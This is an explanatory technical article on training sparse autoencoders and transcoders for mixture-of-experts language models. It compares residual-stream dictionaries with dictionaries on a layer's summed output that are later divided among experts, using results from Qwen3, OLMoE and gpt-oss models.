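# Sparse autoencoders and transcoders for mixture-of-experts language models

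## Routed layers, sparse dictionaries and where a dictionary can be placed

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each vector inside the larger network as a combination of a few entries from a long learned list. The list is called a dictionary, and its entries are called features. Researchers hope that a person can say what each feature stands for. A transcoder takes the input to one part of the network and predicts that part's output, also as a combination of a few features. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained network produces its behavior.

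Researchers developed sparse autoencoders and transcoders mostly on dense language models, where every token (a word or a piece of one) passes through the same feed-forward network at a given layer. Many current models are instead mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which have many feed-forward networks in each layer and send each token through only a few of them. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) includes a June 2026 ranking by blind human votes, in which the seven open-weight models above the best dense one are all MoE models. An MoE layer has more places to attach a dictionary than a dense layer does, and what the dictionary captures depends on where it is attached.

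### The residual stream and the dense layer

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all large language models, keeps one running vector for each token. This is the residual stream, and its length d is the model's width. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward sublayer, which works on one token at a time. Each sublayer reads the stream, computes an update and adds it:

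r_next = r + Δ_attention + Δ_feed-forward

Sublayers only add to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier sublayers. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) bases its method on this property.

Inside the feed-forward sublayer, two matrices turn the input x into two lists of n numbers. The network passes one list through a smooth threshold function, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and maps the result back to width d with a third matrix. In the common version that Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write out, this is

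h = Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x), with output W_down h

where ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication and Swish(z) is z times the logistic function of z, so it is close to z for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. The n entries of h are the neurons. Each neuron owns one column of W_down, a fixed direction in the residual stream, and the sublayer's output is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's value. If every neuron stood for one concept, one could read the layer neuron by neuron and nobody would need a dictionary.

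### How a routed layer works

An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with N of them, called experts, and adds a router, which is usually one matrix. For one token with input x, the layer works as follows.

1. The router multiplies x by its matrix W_r, which gives one score per expert.
2. A softmax turns the N scores into positive numbers that sum to one.
3. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores. The others do not run at all.
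4. Each selected expert computes its output E_j(x), and the layer multiplies that output by the expert's routing weight g_j and adds up the results.

With g_j set to zero for every expert that the router did not select, the layer's output is

y = Σ g_j E_j(x), summed over j = 1, …, N

Models differ in how they turn softmax probabilities into routing weights. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the layer divides the eight selected probabilities by their sum, so the weights total one. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that at layer 30 these weights fall gradually, from an average of 0.231 for the top-ranked expert to 0.074 for the eighth. OLMoE-1B-7B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, does not do this division. Its weights total less than one, and the total varies by token, so the size of y depends partly on the combined probability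 of the eight chosen experts. A dictionary that reconstructs y must also reproduce this variation in size.

Some models add a shared expert, which runs on every token whatever the router selects. In *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), a comparison of ways to adapt trained models, the complete formula is

y = Σ g_j E_j(x) + c(x) E_shared(x)

where c(x) is either fixed at one or a learned gate. Qwen3.5 has a gate: a sigmoid, according to Keras' *Qwen3_5MoeBackbone model*, scales the shared expert's output. The usual reason for a shared expert is that processing which every token needs can then sit in one place, instead of in a copy inside each routed expert.

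Left alone, training tends to ruin this arrangement. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, describe the failure: the router collapses onto a few experts and the rest stay undertrained. The habit feeds itself, since an expert that receives more tokens improves faster and so earns higher scores. Developers therefore add a load-balancing term to the training loss. A common form is

L_bal = N Σ f_j p_j

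Here f_j measures how often the router selects expert j in a batch, and p_j is that expert's average softmax probability over the same batch. The sum is large when the most frequently selected experts also have the highest probabilities, so minimizing it spreads tokens more evenly across experts. A coefficient weights this term relative to the main objective, and a large coefficient hurts performance, at least in fine-tuning. *An Empirical Study* fine-tuned three trained models and found that average task scores dropped from 68.5 to 58.6 percent when the coefficient was raised from zero to 0.1.

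Load balancing can affect what each expert specializes in. Lasy and colleagues argue that if a batch covers only a few subjects, the balancing term forces the router to spread each subject over many experts, which would work against having one expert for medicine and another for law. This argument depends on batches being small. OLMoE trained on batches of 4 million tokens, about a thousand full-length sequences, and it is not clear that so many sequences would cover only a few subjects.

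### Six models and their dimensions

Experts have become smaller and more numerous. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) explains that, for the same total and active parameters, many small experts allow more combinations than a few large ones. Choosing two experts out of eight gives 28 possible pairs, while choosing eight out of 128 gives about 1.4 trillion possible sets. *MoRE* (2026), a paper on more efficient routing, lists Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B among recent models, with 512 experts per layer and ten active.

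The table below lists models that come up repeatedly in work on dictionaries and experts. In names such as 35B-A3B, the first number is the total parameter count and the second is the number of parameters active on each token, both in billions.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Active per token | Shared expert | Model width | Neurons per routed expert | Total neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
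| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | none | 4,096 | 14,336 | 114,688 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | none | 2,048 | 1,024 | 65,536 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | none | 2,048 | 768 | 98,304 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 256 | 8 | 1 (512 neurons) | 2,048 | 512 | 131,584 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | none | 2,880 | 2,880 | 92,160 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 128 | 8 | 1 (2,112 neurons) | 2,816 | 704 | 92,224 |

The last column is the number of routed experts times the neurons in each, plus the neurons in any shared expert. The OLMoE figures come from Hugging Face's *OLMoE-1B-7B-0125 / config.json*, and the Mixtral figures come from *Mixtral-v0.1-8x7B / config.json*, a copy that a third party uploaded to Hugging Face. The figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI's small open-weight model) come from *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, which draws on the developers' reports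 and configurations. NVIDIA's *GPT OSS* gives the same dimensions for gpt-oss-20b. The Qwen3.5 figures come from Qwen's model card, except for the size of the shared expert, which is the default in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. Gemma's expert counts come from Google's model card on Hugging Face, and its widths come from a third-party configuration file on the same site.

The total number of neurons per layer varies only by a factor of two across these models, so a dictionary for a whole layer has to account for a roughly similar number in each. The size of one expert, however, varies by a factor of 28. A dictionary for one expert has to account for 14,336 neurons in Mixtral, more than some entire dense layers contain, and 512 in Qwen3.5. Only a small fraction of a layer's neurons run on a given token, such as 6,144 of 98,304 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

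### Superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions by letting concepts share them. Lasy and colleagues take this idea from Elhage and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that concepts can share space with little interference when they seldom occur together.

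The reason is easy to see in a formula. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more if each pair may overlap slightly. Suppose a network stores concept i along a direction v_i of length one, and the current vector is the sum of a_i v_i over the concepts present. Measuring how much of concept i the vector contains, by taking the dot product with v_i, gives

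a_i + Σ a_m (v_i · v_m), summed over the other concepts m

The second term is interference. It stays small when only a handful of concepts are present, because most of the a_m are then zero, but it would be much larger than the first term if hundreds were present at once. The network therefore gains capacity with little interference as long as few concepts are present together. It also becomes harder to inspect, because no single neuron or coordinate now corresponds to one concept.

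### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the packing. It expands an activation x into a much longer list of numbers, forces nearly all of them to zero, and rebuilds x from the rest:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each feature's encoder, a row of W_enc, determines how strongly the feature activates. Its decoder, a column of W_dec, is the direction the feature contributes to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

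The function σ produces the sparsity and is typically either ReLU or TopK. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which alone does not make the activations sparse enough, so training adds a penalty proportional to their sum. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Zhuo et al. and Lasy et al. both use TopK in their work on MoE models.

Two numbers, L0 and explained variance, describe the result. L0, or the sparsity budget, is the number of features allowed to be active on one token. TopK sets it directly, while with ReLU researchers tune the sparsity penalty and then measure the average L0. Explained variance is one minus the squared error divided by the target's total variation around its mean. Because that variation depends on the target, the same percentage at two places in a model does not necessarily mean the same quality.

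The SAEs that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-30B-A3B have 2²⁰ features (a little over a million) for activations of 2,048 numbers, so each SAE's encoder and decoder together hold about 4.3 billion weights. That is about seven times as many as the 0.6 billion in all 128 experts of the underlying layer. Having to train so many weights at each layer is one reason to look at alternatives.

### Transcoders

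A transcoder has the same two equations and a different target. It reads the input x of a feed-forward layer, and training compares its output with what the layer produces from x. For a dense layer MLP(x), Dunefsky and colleagues minimize

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations and λ sets the price of using features.

The change of target makes the task a different one. An SAE could copy its input perfectly if nothing limited the number of active features, so the whole difficulty comes from sparsity. A transcoder without any such limit would still have to approximate a nonlinear function it has never been given, only shown examples of. In return it offers an account of the computation. An SAE feature in a layer's output shows what the layer wrote, but tracing that feature back through the layer means going through a great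 many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. With a transcoder in place of the layer, Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct effect of feature i in one layer on feature m in a later layer is

z_i × (decoder of i · encoder of m)

The first factor changes with the input, but the second depends only on the trained weights, so one can compute it once for all inputs. The paper's example is a feature for Polish surnames. Running the model on one sentence can show that this feature helped activate a later one, but it can't show whether English surnames would have done the same, which one can work out from the weights.

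To compare readability, the same authors examined 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE in Pythia-410M, a small dense model, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's. This difference is too small to favor either, and the largest model they tried had 1.4 billion parameters and no routing. As with any stand-in, there is also a risk that a transcoder can match a layer's outputs on the training text while computing them differently from the layer itself.

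### Where a dictionary can go

The residual stream is the oldest and simplest site. An SAE there takes as input the running vector between layers, which includes everything that attention and feed-forward layers have added so far. The method is the same for dense and routed models, so tools from dense models carry over unchanged. However, the MoE layer's output is only one term in a long sum, so a feature found in the stream may have entered it twenty layers earlier, and the vector does not record which expert contributed any part of it.

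An SAE on the summed output y isolates that term. It captures what one layer adds, after the router has weighted the experts and the layer has combined them. Experts are not lost from view here, because addition is easy to reverse on paper. Substituting the formula for y into the encoder gives, for an active feature i with encoder w_i and bias b_i,

z_i = Σ g_j (w_i · E_j(x)) + b_i

and each term in the sum is one expert's share. Zhuo and colleagues use this exact decomposition to divide a finished dictionary among the experts. A whole-layer SAE has no access to the steps by which an expert turned x into E_j(x), though. And it learns only directions that survive the addition: if two experts regularly write opposite components that cancel, nothing in y prompts the dictionary to learn a feature for them.

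A transcoder that maps the layer's input to its summed output also models the computation, treating the router and all the experts as one function. This function is harder to approximate than a dense layer because routing makes it discontinuous. When a tiny change in x swaps the eighth-ranked expert for the ninth, y jumps by the routing weight times the difference between the two experts' outputs. A ReLU transcoder is continuous, so it can only smooth over these jumps. If it still fits well, its features can be linked from layer to layer through the weights, but they are features of the layer as a whole, and their relation to particular experts must be established separately.

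A dictionary can also be trained on a single expert. Each expert is an ordinary feed-forward network, so the usual methods apply to an SAE on its output or a transcoder from x to E_j(x), though one must choose whether to include the routing weight in the target. A full set of these small dictionaries, each running only when the model's router selects its expert, makes an expert-aligned dictionary. This keeps the experts separate from the start, and many experts have fewer neurons than the model has dimensions, which confines their outputs to part of the space. One drawback is the amount of data required. With balanced routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an expert processes one token in sixteen, so its dictionary needs sixteen times as much text to get as many examples as a whole-layer dictionary would. A concept that several experts help to write will also appear in several dictionaries with nothing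 to connect the copies, and a concept that emerges only from the sum of their outputs may not appear at all.

The remaining option is to train no dictionary and interpret neurons, or whole experts, directly. Herbst and colleagues point out that fitting a dictionary at every layer takes a lot of compute, and report that neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than neurons in dense layers, which would make this option reasonable. Neurons and experts are actual parts of the model, so using them involves no reconstruction error. However, the neurons can still be polysemantic, and a concept spread over thirty neurons of an expert can't be read as a single unit without some way to combine them. Interpreting the units also takes work. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts across its 48 layers, few enough for a language model to describe one at a time, but it has about 4.7 million neurons.

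## The case for residual-stream dictionaries that ignore the experts

An expert can affect later layers and the choice of the next token only by adding its weighted output to the residual stream. A dictionary trained on the stream at a given depth therefore works from everything the rest of the model could still use, whether one feed-forward network or eight experts together contributed to it.

On this view, a dictionary loses little by ignoring the experts. It misses components that cancel between experts, but those components cannot affect later layers. If eight experts each contribute a small part of one concept, the residual stream contains their sum, which is a single direction the dictionary can learn.

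There is also the practical advantage that methods from dense models need no changes. This includes steering, the most common way to use a feature. To steer a model, one adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction v to the stream while the model runs:

r′ = r + αv

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues from SAE releases for several model families that SAEs pick up general properties of language models. But most of those models are dense, so the case for MoE models has to rest on dictionaries trained on MoE models.

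### Qwen-Scope

Alibaba's Qwen team has released such dictionaries for two MoE models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 40. In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of these two models and five dense Qwen models. Each layer of the two MoE models has one SAE with 32K features and a sparsity budget of 50, and another with 128K features and a budget of 100, for a total of 176 SAEs.

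The training procedure is the same for dense and MoE models. The team collected activations on its own pretraining data and used TopK to enforce the budget. It also added a small loss term to reduce dead features, which never activate. By the end of training, almost every SAE had a negligible number of them.

The one deliberate difference is that the MoE models also have larger dictionaries. For the dense models, the number of features is always 16 times the model's width. The MoE models have dictionaries at that ratio too, but also have 128K-feature ones, at 64 times the width. *Qwen-Scope* briefly states that the extra features are there to capture finer-grained structure. They may be necessary because width is probably a poor guide to how many concepts an MoE model stores. Qwen3-30B-A3B has a width of 2,048, the same as the dense Qwen3-1.7B, so a rule based on width would give both models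 32K features even though the MoE model has almost 18 times as many parameters.

It is harder to tell from this release whether the extra features help, because the larger SAEs also have a larger sparsity budget, and either could explain an improvement over the smaller ones. Ignoring the experts makes a dictionary simpler to set up, but the dictionary can still be large. Each of the larger SAEs has about 0.54 billion weights, nearly as many as all the experts in a Qwen3-30B-A3B layer combined, and a full set for the model has about 26 billion.

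The release makes a matched comparison possible, because Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B have the same width and both have SAEs with 32K features and a budget of 50. But the team's account of the training includes no explained-variance figures, so it does not show whether the stream of an MoE model is harder to reconstruct than that of a dense model. The only difference it mentions is in outliers, activations of extreme length that the team discarded because they destabilized training. These occurred most often in two dense models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token of a text.

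One application in *Qwen-Scope* covers an MoE model as well as dense ones. It targets endless repetition, in which a model gets stuck in a loop. Reinforcement learning has trouble correcting this failure because it is rare, which leaves few examples to penalize. The team looked for features whose activation grew between the first and last occurrence of the same token in a loop. On Qwen3-8B, strengthening these features caused repetition and suppressing them reduced it. The features also activated during legitimate repetition, such as copying out a user's question, so training the model to suppress them could have done damage. Instead, the team used them to steer the model toward repetition for one answer in each sampled group, and sampled the rest as usual. Ordinary training then penalized the looping answer.

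The team tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In all three, the share of looping answers on about 10,000 held-out prompts quickly fell very low, while training without the steered answers reduced it only modestly. Effects on other abilities were mixed. Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 5.8 points on a multilingual math test, compared with 1.1 points when trained without the steered answers, but lost about one point on a commonsense reasoning test. The smaller dense models had a similar mixture of gains and losses.

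So a method based on residual-stream features worked on an MoE model without being adapted to its experts. The experiment is weaker evidence for the SAE itself, because the baseline had no artificial bad examples, and a cruder way of producing repetitive text might have worked as well.

### Dictionaries for gpt-oss, OLMoE and larger models

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion per token, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*. Andy Arditi made the main public set of SAEs for it. Neuronpedia, a site for browsing features, lists these SAEs with 131K features each on its page *gpt-oss-20b* (2025), and its *Fall update* adds that the site has automatically generated labels for the features. The SAEs use BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that applies the budget of active features to a whole batch, so some tokens can have more active features than others. Goodfire,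 an interpretability company, also made an SAE for layer 15 of this model for a hackathon in August 2025.

Lasy and colleagues measured how well Arditi's SAEs reconstruct the residual stream, and trained their own SAEs on four of OLMoE's 16 layers. Training all four took about two hours on one A100 GPU, with 100 million tokens of text. The table gives explained variance, with the layer in brackets.

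| Model | Features | Sparsity budget | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 32,768 | 32 | 99.3% (3), 97.6% (7), 93.6% (11), 78.2% (15) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 131,072 | 64 | 95.0% (4), 89.9% (8), 82.8% (12), 76.8% (16), 85.4% (20) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 131,072 | 128 | 96.3% (4), 92.3% (8), 86.3% (12), 80.9% (16), 88.3% (20) |

Layer numbers differ between sources. Lasy and colleagues number each SAE by the layer that reads the stream next, while the number in Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b · 15-resid-post-aa* refers to the layer that has just written to it. The SAE that Neuronpedia lists under layer 15 therefore appears to be the one under layer 16 in the table.

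By these figures, standard SAEs can fit the stream of an MoE model reasonably well, with few dead features (at most 4.1 percent, in OLMoE's layer 3). In OLMoE the fit gets worse with depth, while in gpt-oss-20b it is worst at layer 16 and then improves. Doubling the budget in gpt-oss-20b adds between one and four points. The two models' scores are not comparable because their dictionaries differ in size and budget. Parts of the stream that pass through a layer unchanged may also inflate the scores.

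Explained variance also doesn't measure how well a model performs when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. In the dense Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that doubling the budget from 80 to 160 barely changed explained variance but generally brought that performance closer to the original model's. A few percent of the variance can evidently matter a good deal to later layers.

SAEs for larger models are less well documented. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) announced two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, an MoE model with 671 billion parameters, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics. The repository name, *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, points to layer 37, but neither the announcement nor the model card gives reconstruction figures or specifies whether the SAEs read the residual stream or another part of that layer. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier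 scale* reports collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, an MoE model with about a trillion parameters, so model size does not seem to prevent data collection. There appears to be no documented residual-stream SAE for Mixtral. A Hugging Face user, Xmaster6y, uploaded a set of SAEs as *Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1-saes*, but the model card is empty.

DeepSeek R1 responded to steering in two unusual ways. Steering failed when Goodfire applied it from the first token of the model's reasoning, and worked only after the model had written its usual opening phrase about what the user had asked. When the researchers strengthened some features too far, the model returned to its original behavior before becoming incoherent. They suspect that training on reasoning leads a model to detect and correct its own confusion, though they had not yet studied this systematically.

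Routing might play a part too. Ignoring the normalization before the router, adding αv to the stream changes the score of expert j by α(w_j · v), where w_j is that expert's row of the router matrix. A large enough α will replace some of the selected experts with others, which makes the layer's output jump. This can't happen in a dense model. The steering formula is the same as for dense models, but its effects may differ, and one could check by counting how often steering sends tokens to different experts.

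### Comparing an MoE model with a dense one

If the residual stream is the right place to ignore the experts, its contents should look similar in MoE and dense models. A crosscoder can test this. It is a variant of the SAE that reads activations from two models on the same text and describes both with a single list of features. Each feature i has one activation z_i on a given token but two decoders, u_i for the MoE model and v_i for the dense one:

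x̂_MoE = Σ z_i u_i and x̂_dense = Σ z_i v_i

Training minimizes the sum of the two reconstruction errors, under a limit on sparsity. If a concept exists in only one model, its decoder for the other model should shrink toward zero. One can therefore sort the features by comparing the lengths of their decoders:

Δ_i = ½ [1 + (‖v_i‖ − ‖u_i‖) / max(‖v_i‖, ‖u_i‖)]

This is 0 for a feature found only in the MoE model, 1 for a feature found only in the dense model, and 0.5 when the feature's two decoder vectors are equally long.

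Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, applied this to a small dense model and a small MoE model, with five layers each and equal numbers of active parameters. They trained both from scratch on about a billion tokens, split equally between scientific papers, code and simple English stories. They then trained a crosscoder on the outputs of the third layer, and it explained about 87 percent of the variance. It found 18,940 shared features, plus 3,226 that they class as belonging only to the dense model and 910 only to the MoE model.

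The dense model thus had about 3.5 times as many features of its own as the MoE model. Chaudhari and colleagues also describe the MoE model's own features as more specialized, but their measurements do not clearly support this. Those features activated more often than the shared ones, while the dense model's own features activated less often. A feature that responds to a narrow concept would normally activate rarely, so on this measure the dense model's features look more specialized. Reading examples of what each feature responds to could settle the question, but the researchers leave that to future work.

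The counts depend on choices in the method. The researchers classed a feature as MoE-only if Δ was below 0.3, which means its dense decoder is less than 60 percent as long as its MoE decoder. An "MoE-only" feature can therefore still have a sizable role in the dense model. The values of Δ also did not fall into three clear groups, so any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

The treatment of shared features is another problem. In a first attempt, many features had decoders of similar length but unrelated directions in the two models. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder was overestimating what the models share, so they switched to a version that reserves some features as shared and gives each of these the same decoder in both models. But separately trained models have no reason to use the same coordinates, so the same concept could easily have unrelated directions in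 each, and the original features may have been shared after all. The researchers also had to raise the sparsity penalty on the reserved features from the usual 10 or 20 percent of the penalty on the others to about 70 percent.

About 82 percent of the features fell in the shared range, which is consistent with MoE and dense models representing much the same information in the residual stream. The evidence is weak because it comes from one pair of very small models and relies on a debatable definition of "shared."

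### Finding out who wrote a feature

The main objection to training dictionaries on the residual stream is that you can't tell from a feature which expert wrote it, or whether the current layer wrote it at all. Someone studying what the experts do learns only that the concept is present.

In principle one can divide the feature's activation into shares, as with a dictionary on a single layer's output, but the sum now runs over every earlier layer. For a feature with encoder w, the quantity that determines its activation is

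w · r = w · r_0 + Σ w · a_l + Σ Σ g_lj (w · E_lj)

Here r_0 is the token's starting vector, a_l is the attention output of layer l, and the last term runs over the experts selected in every layer so far. After 30 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, this gives 271 terms for each feature on each token: one for the starting vector, 30 for attention and 240 for experts. The calculation is exact, but the result may be spread over dozens of small contributions, some of which cancel others. As with a single layer, it also doesn't show how each expert computed its contribution.

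Defenders of residual-stream dictionaries can reply that many uses don't require information about the experts. Steering acts on the stream directly, and classification only requires a feature to activate on the right texts. To detect toxic language, *Qwen-Scope* selects a few features that activate more often on toxic examples than on clean ones, and flags a text if any of them activates on any token. With no further training, this method reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.90 on English text in both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. With a tenth of the labeled examples, it kept about 99 percent of its performance.

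Features can also guide the choice of training data. The same team looked for safety-related features in Qwen3-8B that existing training examples did not activate, had a language model write new examples for them, and kept those that activated the intended feature. Fine-tuning on 4,000 real and 4,000 synthetic examples gave 77.75 percent accuracy in refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Accuracy was 71.75 percent with 8,000 real examples and 72 percent with synthetic examples written without target features. This experiment had a proper control, so the features do seem to account for the improvement.

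Both of these experiments used dense models. Neither method depends on how a layer computes its output, so there is no obvious reason for them to fail on an MoE model, but the direct evidence is still limited to the repetition experiment and some steering. The reply also doesn't help someone who wants to remove the experts behind a behavior or explain how a particular layer produced a concept. A dictionary on the output of a single MoE layer is a better start for that, because in Qwen3-30B-A3B it leaves eight expert contributions to examine instead of 271 terms.

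## The case for one dictionary on a layer's output, divided among experts afterwards

Researchers have mostly studied what an expert does by counting how often the router selects it on texts with known subjects, such as source code or academic papers. Zhuo and colleagues point out several weaknesses. Someone has to choose the subjects in advance, and a handful of categories is very coarse for a layer with 128 experts. The subject applies to a whole text, but the router chooses experts for each token, so every word of the story in a math word problem counts as mathematics. Counting also treats an expert with a tiny routing weight the same as one that supplies most of the output.

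An alternative is to train one SAE on the summed output of an MoE layer and then calculate how much of each feature's activation came from each expert. The SAE gets no information about the experts, so nothing in its training favors features that belong to only one of them. A concept that several experts write together can still have a single feature, and the calculation shows how much each expert contributed to it.

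### Splitting one activation

The split is possible because the encoder is affine: it multiplies its input by fixed weights and adds a constant. Since the layer output y is a weighted sum of expert outputs, the activation of an active feature i, with encoder w_i and bias b_i, is its bias plus one term for each selected expert:

z_i = b_i + Σ c_ij, where c_ij = g_j (w_i · E_j(x))

Here c_ij is expert j's contribution to feature i on this token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the activation of each active feature is exactly the sum of eight such contributions and a bias.

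Suppose a layer selects three experts with routing weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the feature's bias is 0.1.

| Expert | Routing weight | Encoder · expert output | Contribution | Share of positive contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 87% |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 13% |
| C | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 | 0% |

The contributions total 1.9, and adding the bias gives an activation of 2.0. For the last column, Zhuo and colleagues replace negative contributions with zero and divide each remaining one by their sum, which is 2.3 here:

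share_ij = max(0, c_ij) / Σ max(0, c_im), summed over the selected experts m

They leave out negative contributions because the data on them would be biased. When an expert suppresses a feature strongly enough, the feature is inactive and doesn't enter the statistics, so an average would include only the weaker cases.

This means the shares can't identify an expert whose role is to suppress a feature. They can also be misleading about the experts that remain. Contributions of 10, −9 and 1 produce the same total as contributions of 1, 0 and 1, but the first expert's share is 91 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an average of 1.3 to 2.1 of the eight contributions to an active feature are negative, depending on the layer. Zhuo and colleagues consider this mild, but the count doesn't show how large the negative contributions are.

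The split also doesn't predict what would happen without a given expert. If expert C were removed, Qwen3 would rescale the weights of A and B to 0.625 and 0.375, so that they total one, and the activation would rise from 2.0 to almost 3.0. Subtracting C's contribution would give only 2.4. A real router might also select another expert in C's place.

The same idea has worked for attention layers, which add up the outputs of several heads. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE for all the heads in a layer and split each feature's activation among the heads. They preferred this to one SAE per head because a feature may combine the outputs of several heads. A feature may likewise combine the outputs of several experts.

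Kissane and colleagues' SAE read the attention heads' outputs side by side, before the layer mixed them. Each feature's decoder therefore had a separate section for each head, and the length of that section gave a second estimate of the head's importance to the feature, without running the model on any text. An SAE on y can't provide this because the experts' outputs are already added together. Placing the outputs of all 128 experts side by side would give a vector of 262,144 numbers instead of 2,048. Kissane and colleagues also estimated that at least 90 percent of heads in GPT-2 Small had several unrelated roles, so dividing features among experts in this way may not give each expert a single role.

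### From shares to dominant sets

A share describes one feature on one token. To describe an expert, Zhuo and colleagues average its share of each feature over a large corpus:

s_ij = average of share_ij over all tokens on which feature i is active

An expert's share is zero whenever the router doesn't select it. (The original definition averages over every token in the corpus and then divides by the total for all experts, which gives the same result because the shares on each active token sum to one.) Expert j *dominates* feature i if s_ij is at least 0.2, and the expert's dominant set consists of the features it dominates. If all 128 experts contributed equally to a feature, each would have an average share of about 0.008. At most five experts can dominate the same feature.

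"Dominate" is a strong word here, because an expert can meet the definition without contributing to most of a feature's activations. Suppose the router selects expert A on only a quarter of the tokens that activate a feature, and A's share on those tokens is 87 percent. Its average share across all the feature's active tokens is 22 percent, which is enough to dominate the feature. If the router selected A on only a fifth of the tokens, its average would be 17 percent and it would not dominate the feature. The average also gives weak activations as much weight as strong ones.

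Zhuo and colleagues report results only for a threshold of 0.2. A threshold above 0.5 would allow each feature at most one dominating expert and would leave more features with none. The distribution of s_ij would be useful to know, because a feature's only dominating expert could account for 21 percent of its activation or 95 percent.

### Three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B

Zhuo and colleagues trained a separate SAE at each of layers 4, 30 and 46 of the model, to cover shallow, mid-late and deep positions. Each SAE has 2²⁰ features and was trained on about 3.2 billion tokens. The text came from the training data of Olmo 3, another open model: five eighths was pretraining text, a quarter was step-by-step reasoning and an eighth was examples of following instructions. The sparsity budget started at 1,000 and fell to 100 over the first 10,000 training steps. They then calculated the shares on 1.5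 billion tokens that were not used in training the SAEs.

They first checked whether unequal routing weights alone could explain the unequal contributions. For each active feature on each token, they sorted the eight shares from largest to smallest and averaged them by rank, then did the same for the eight routing weights. At layer 30, the top three shares averaged 0.512, 0.185 and 0.115, while the top three routing weights averaged 0.231, 0.169 and 0.137. The gap was proportionally wider at the eighth rank, where the share averaged 0.005 and the routing weight 0.074. The other two layers showed the same pattern.

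The top expert typically supplies about half (0.512) of the positive contributions to a feature on a given token. Some of this is expected, because the largest of eight unequal shares is always above average. If every way of dividing a feature among eight experts were equally likely, the largest share would average about 0.34. Unequal routing weights would explain part of the difference. The top expert can also change from token to token, so this test doesn't show that particular experts specialize in particular features.

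The dominant sets do address that, because they cover each expert across the corpus. In the table, the overlap between two experts' sets is the number of features in both divided by the number in at least one.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 30 | Layer 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance of the SAE | 87.4% | 74.9% | 92.4% |
| Features with no dominating expert | 7.0% | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Features with exactly one | 57.4% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
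| Features with one or two | 89.9% | 85.1% | 92.7% |
| Features in the smallest dominant set | 362 | 224 | 83 |
| Median overlap between two experts | 0.00011 | 0.00010 | 0.00014 |
| Mean overlap between two experts | 0.0017 | 0.0016 | 0.0021 |
| Pairs of experts with no feature in common | 37.8% | 40.5% | 37.5% |
| Largest overlap between two experts | 0.138 | 0.098 | 0.317 |

Most features therefore have one or two dominating experts, and every expert dominates some features. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that a few dedicated experts drive most features.

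However, 0.008 is probably too low a baseline for this conclusion. A feature might respond to a single rare word that the router always sends to the same eight experts with typical routing weights. Even if all eight wrote equally strongly along the feature's direction, the top expert's average share would be 0.231 and the second expert's would be 0.169. The feature would then have exactly one dominating expert because of the routing weights alone. Routing is unlikely to be that consistent, but a fairer baseline would replace contributions with routing weights on the same tokens and count how many features still had a dominating expert.

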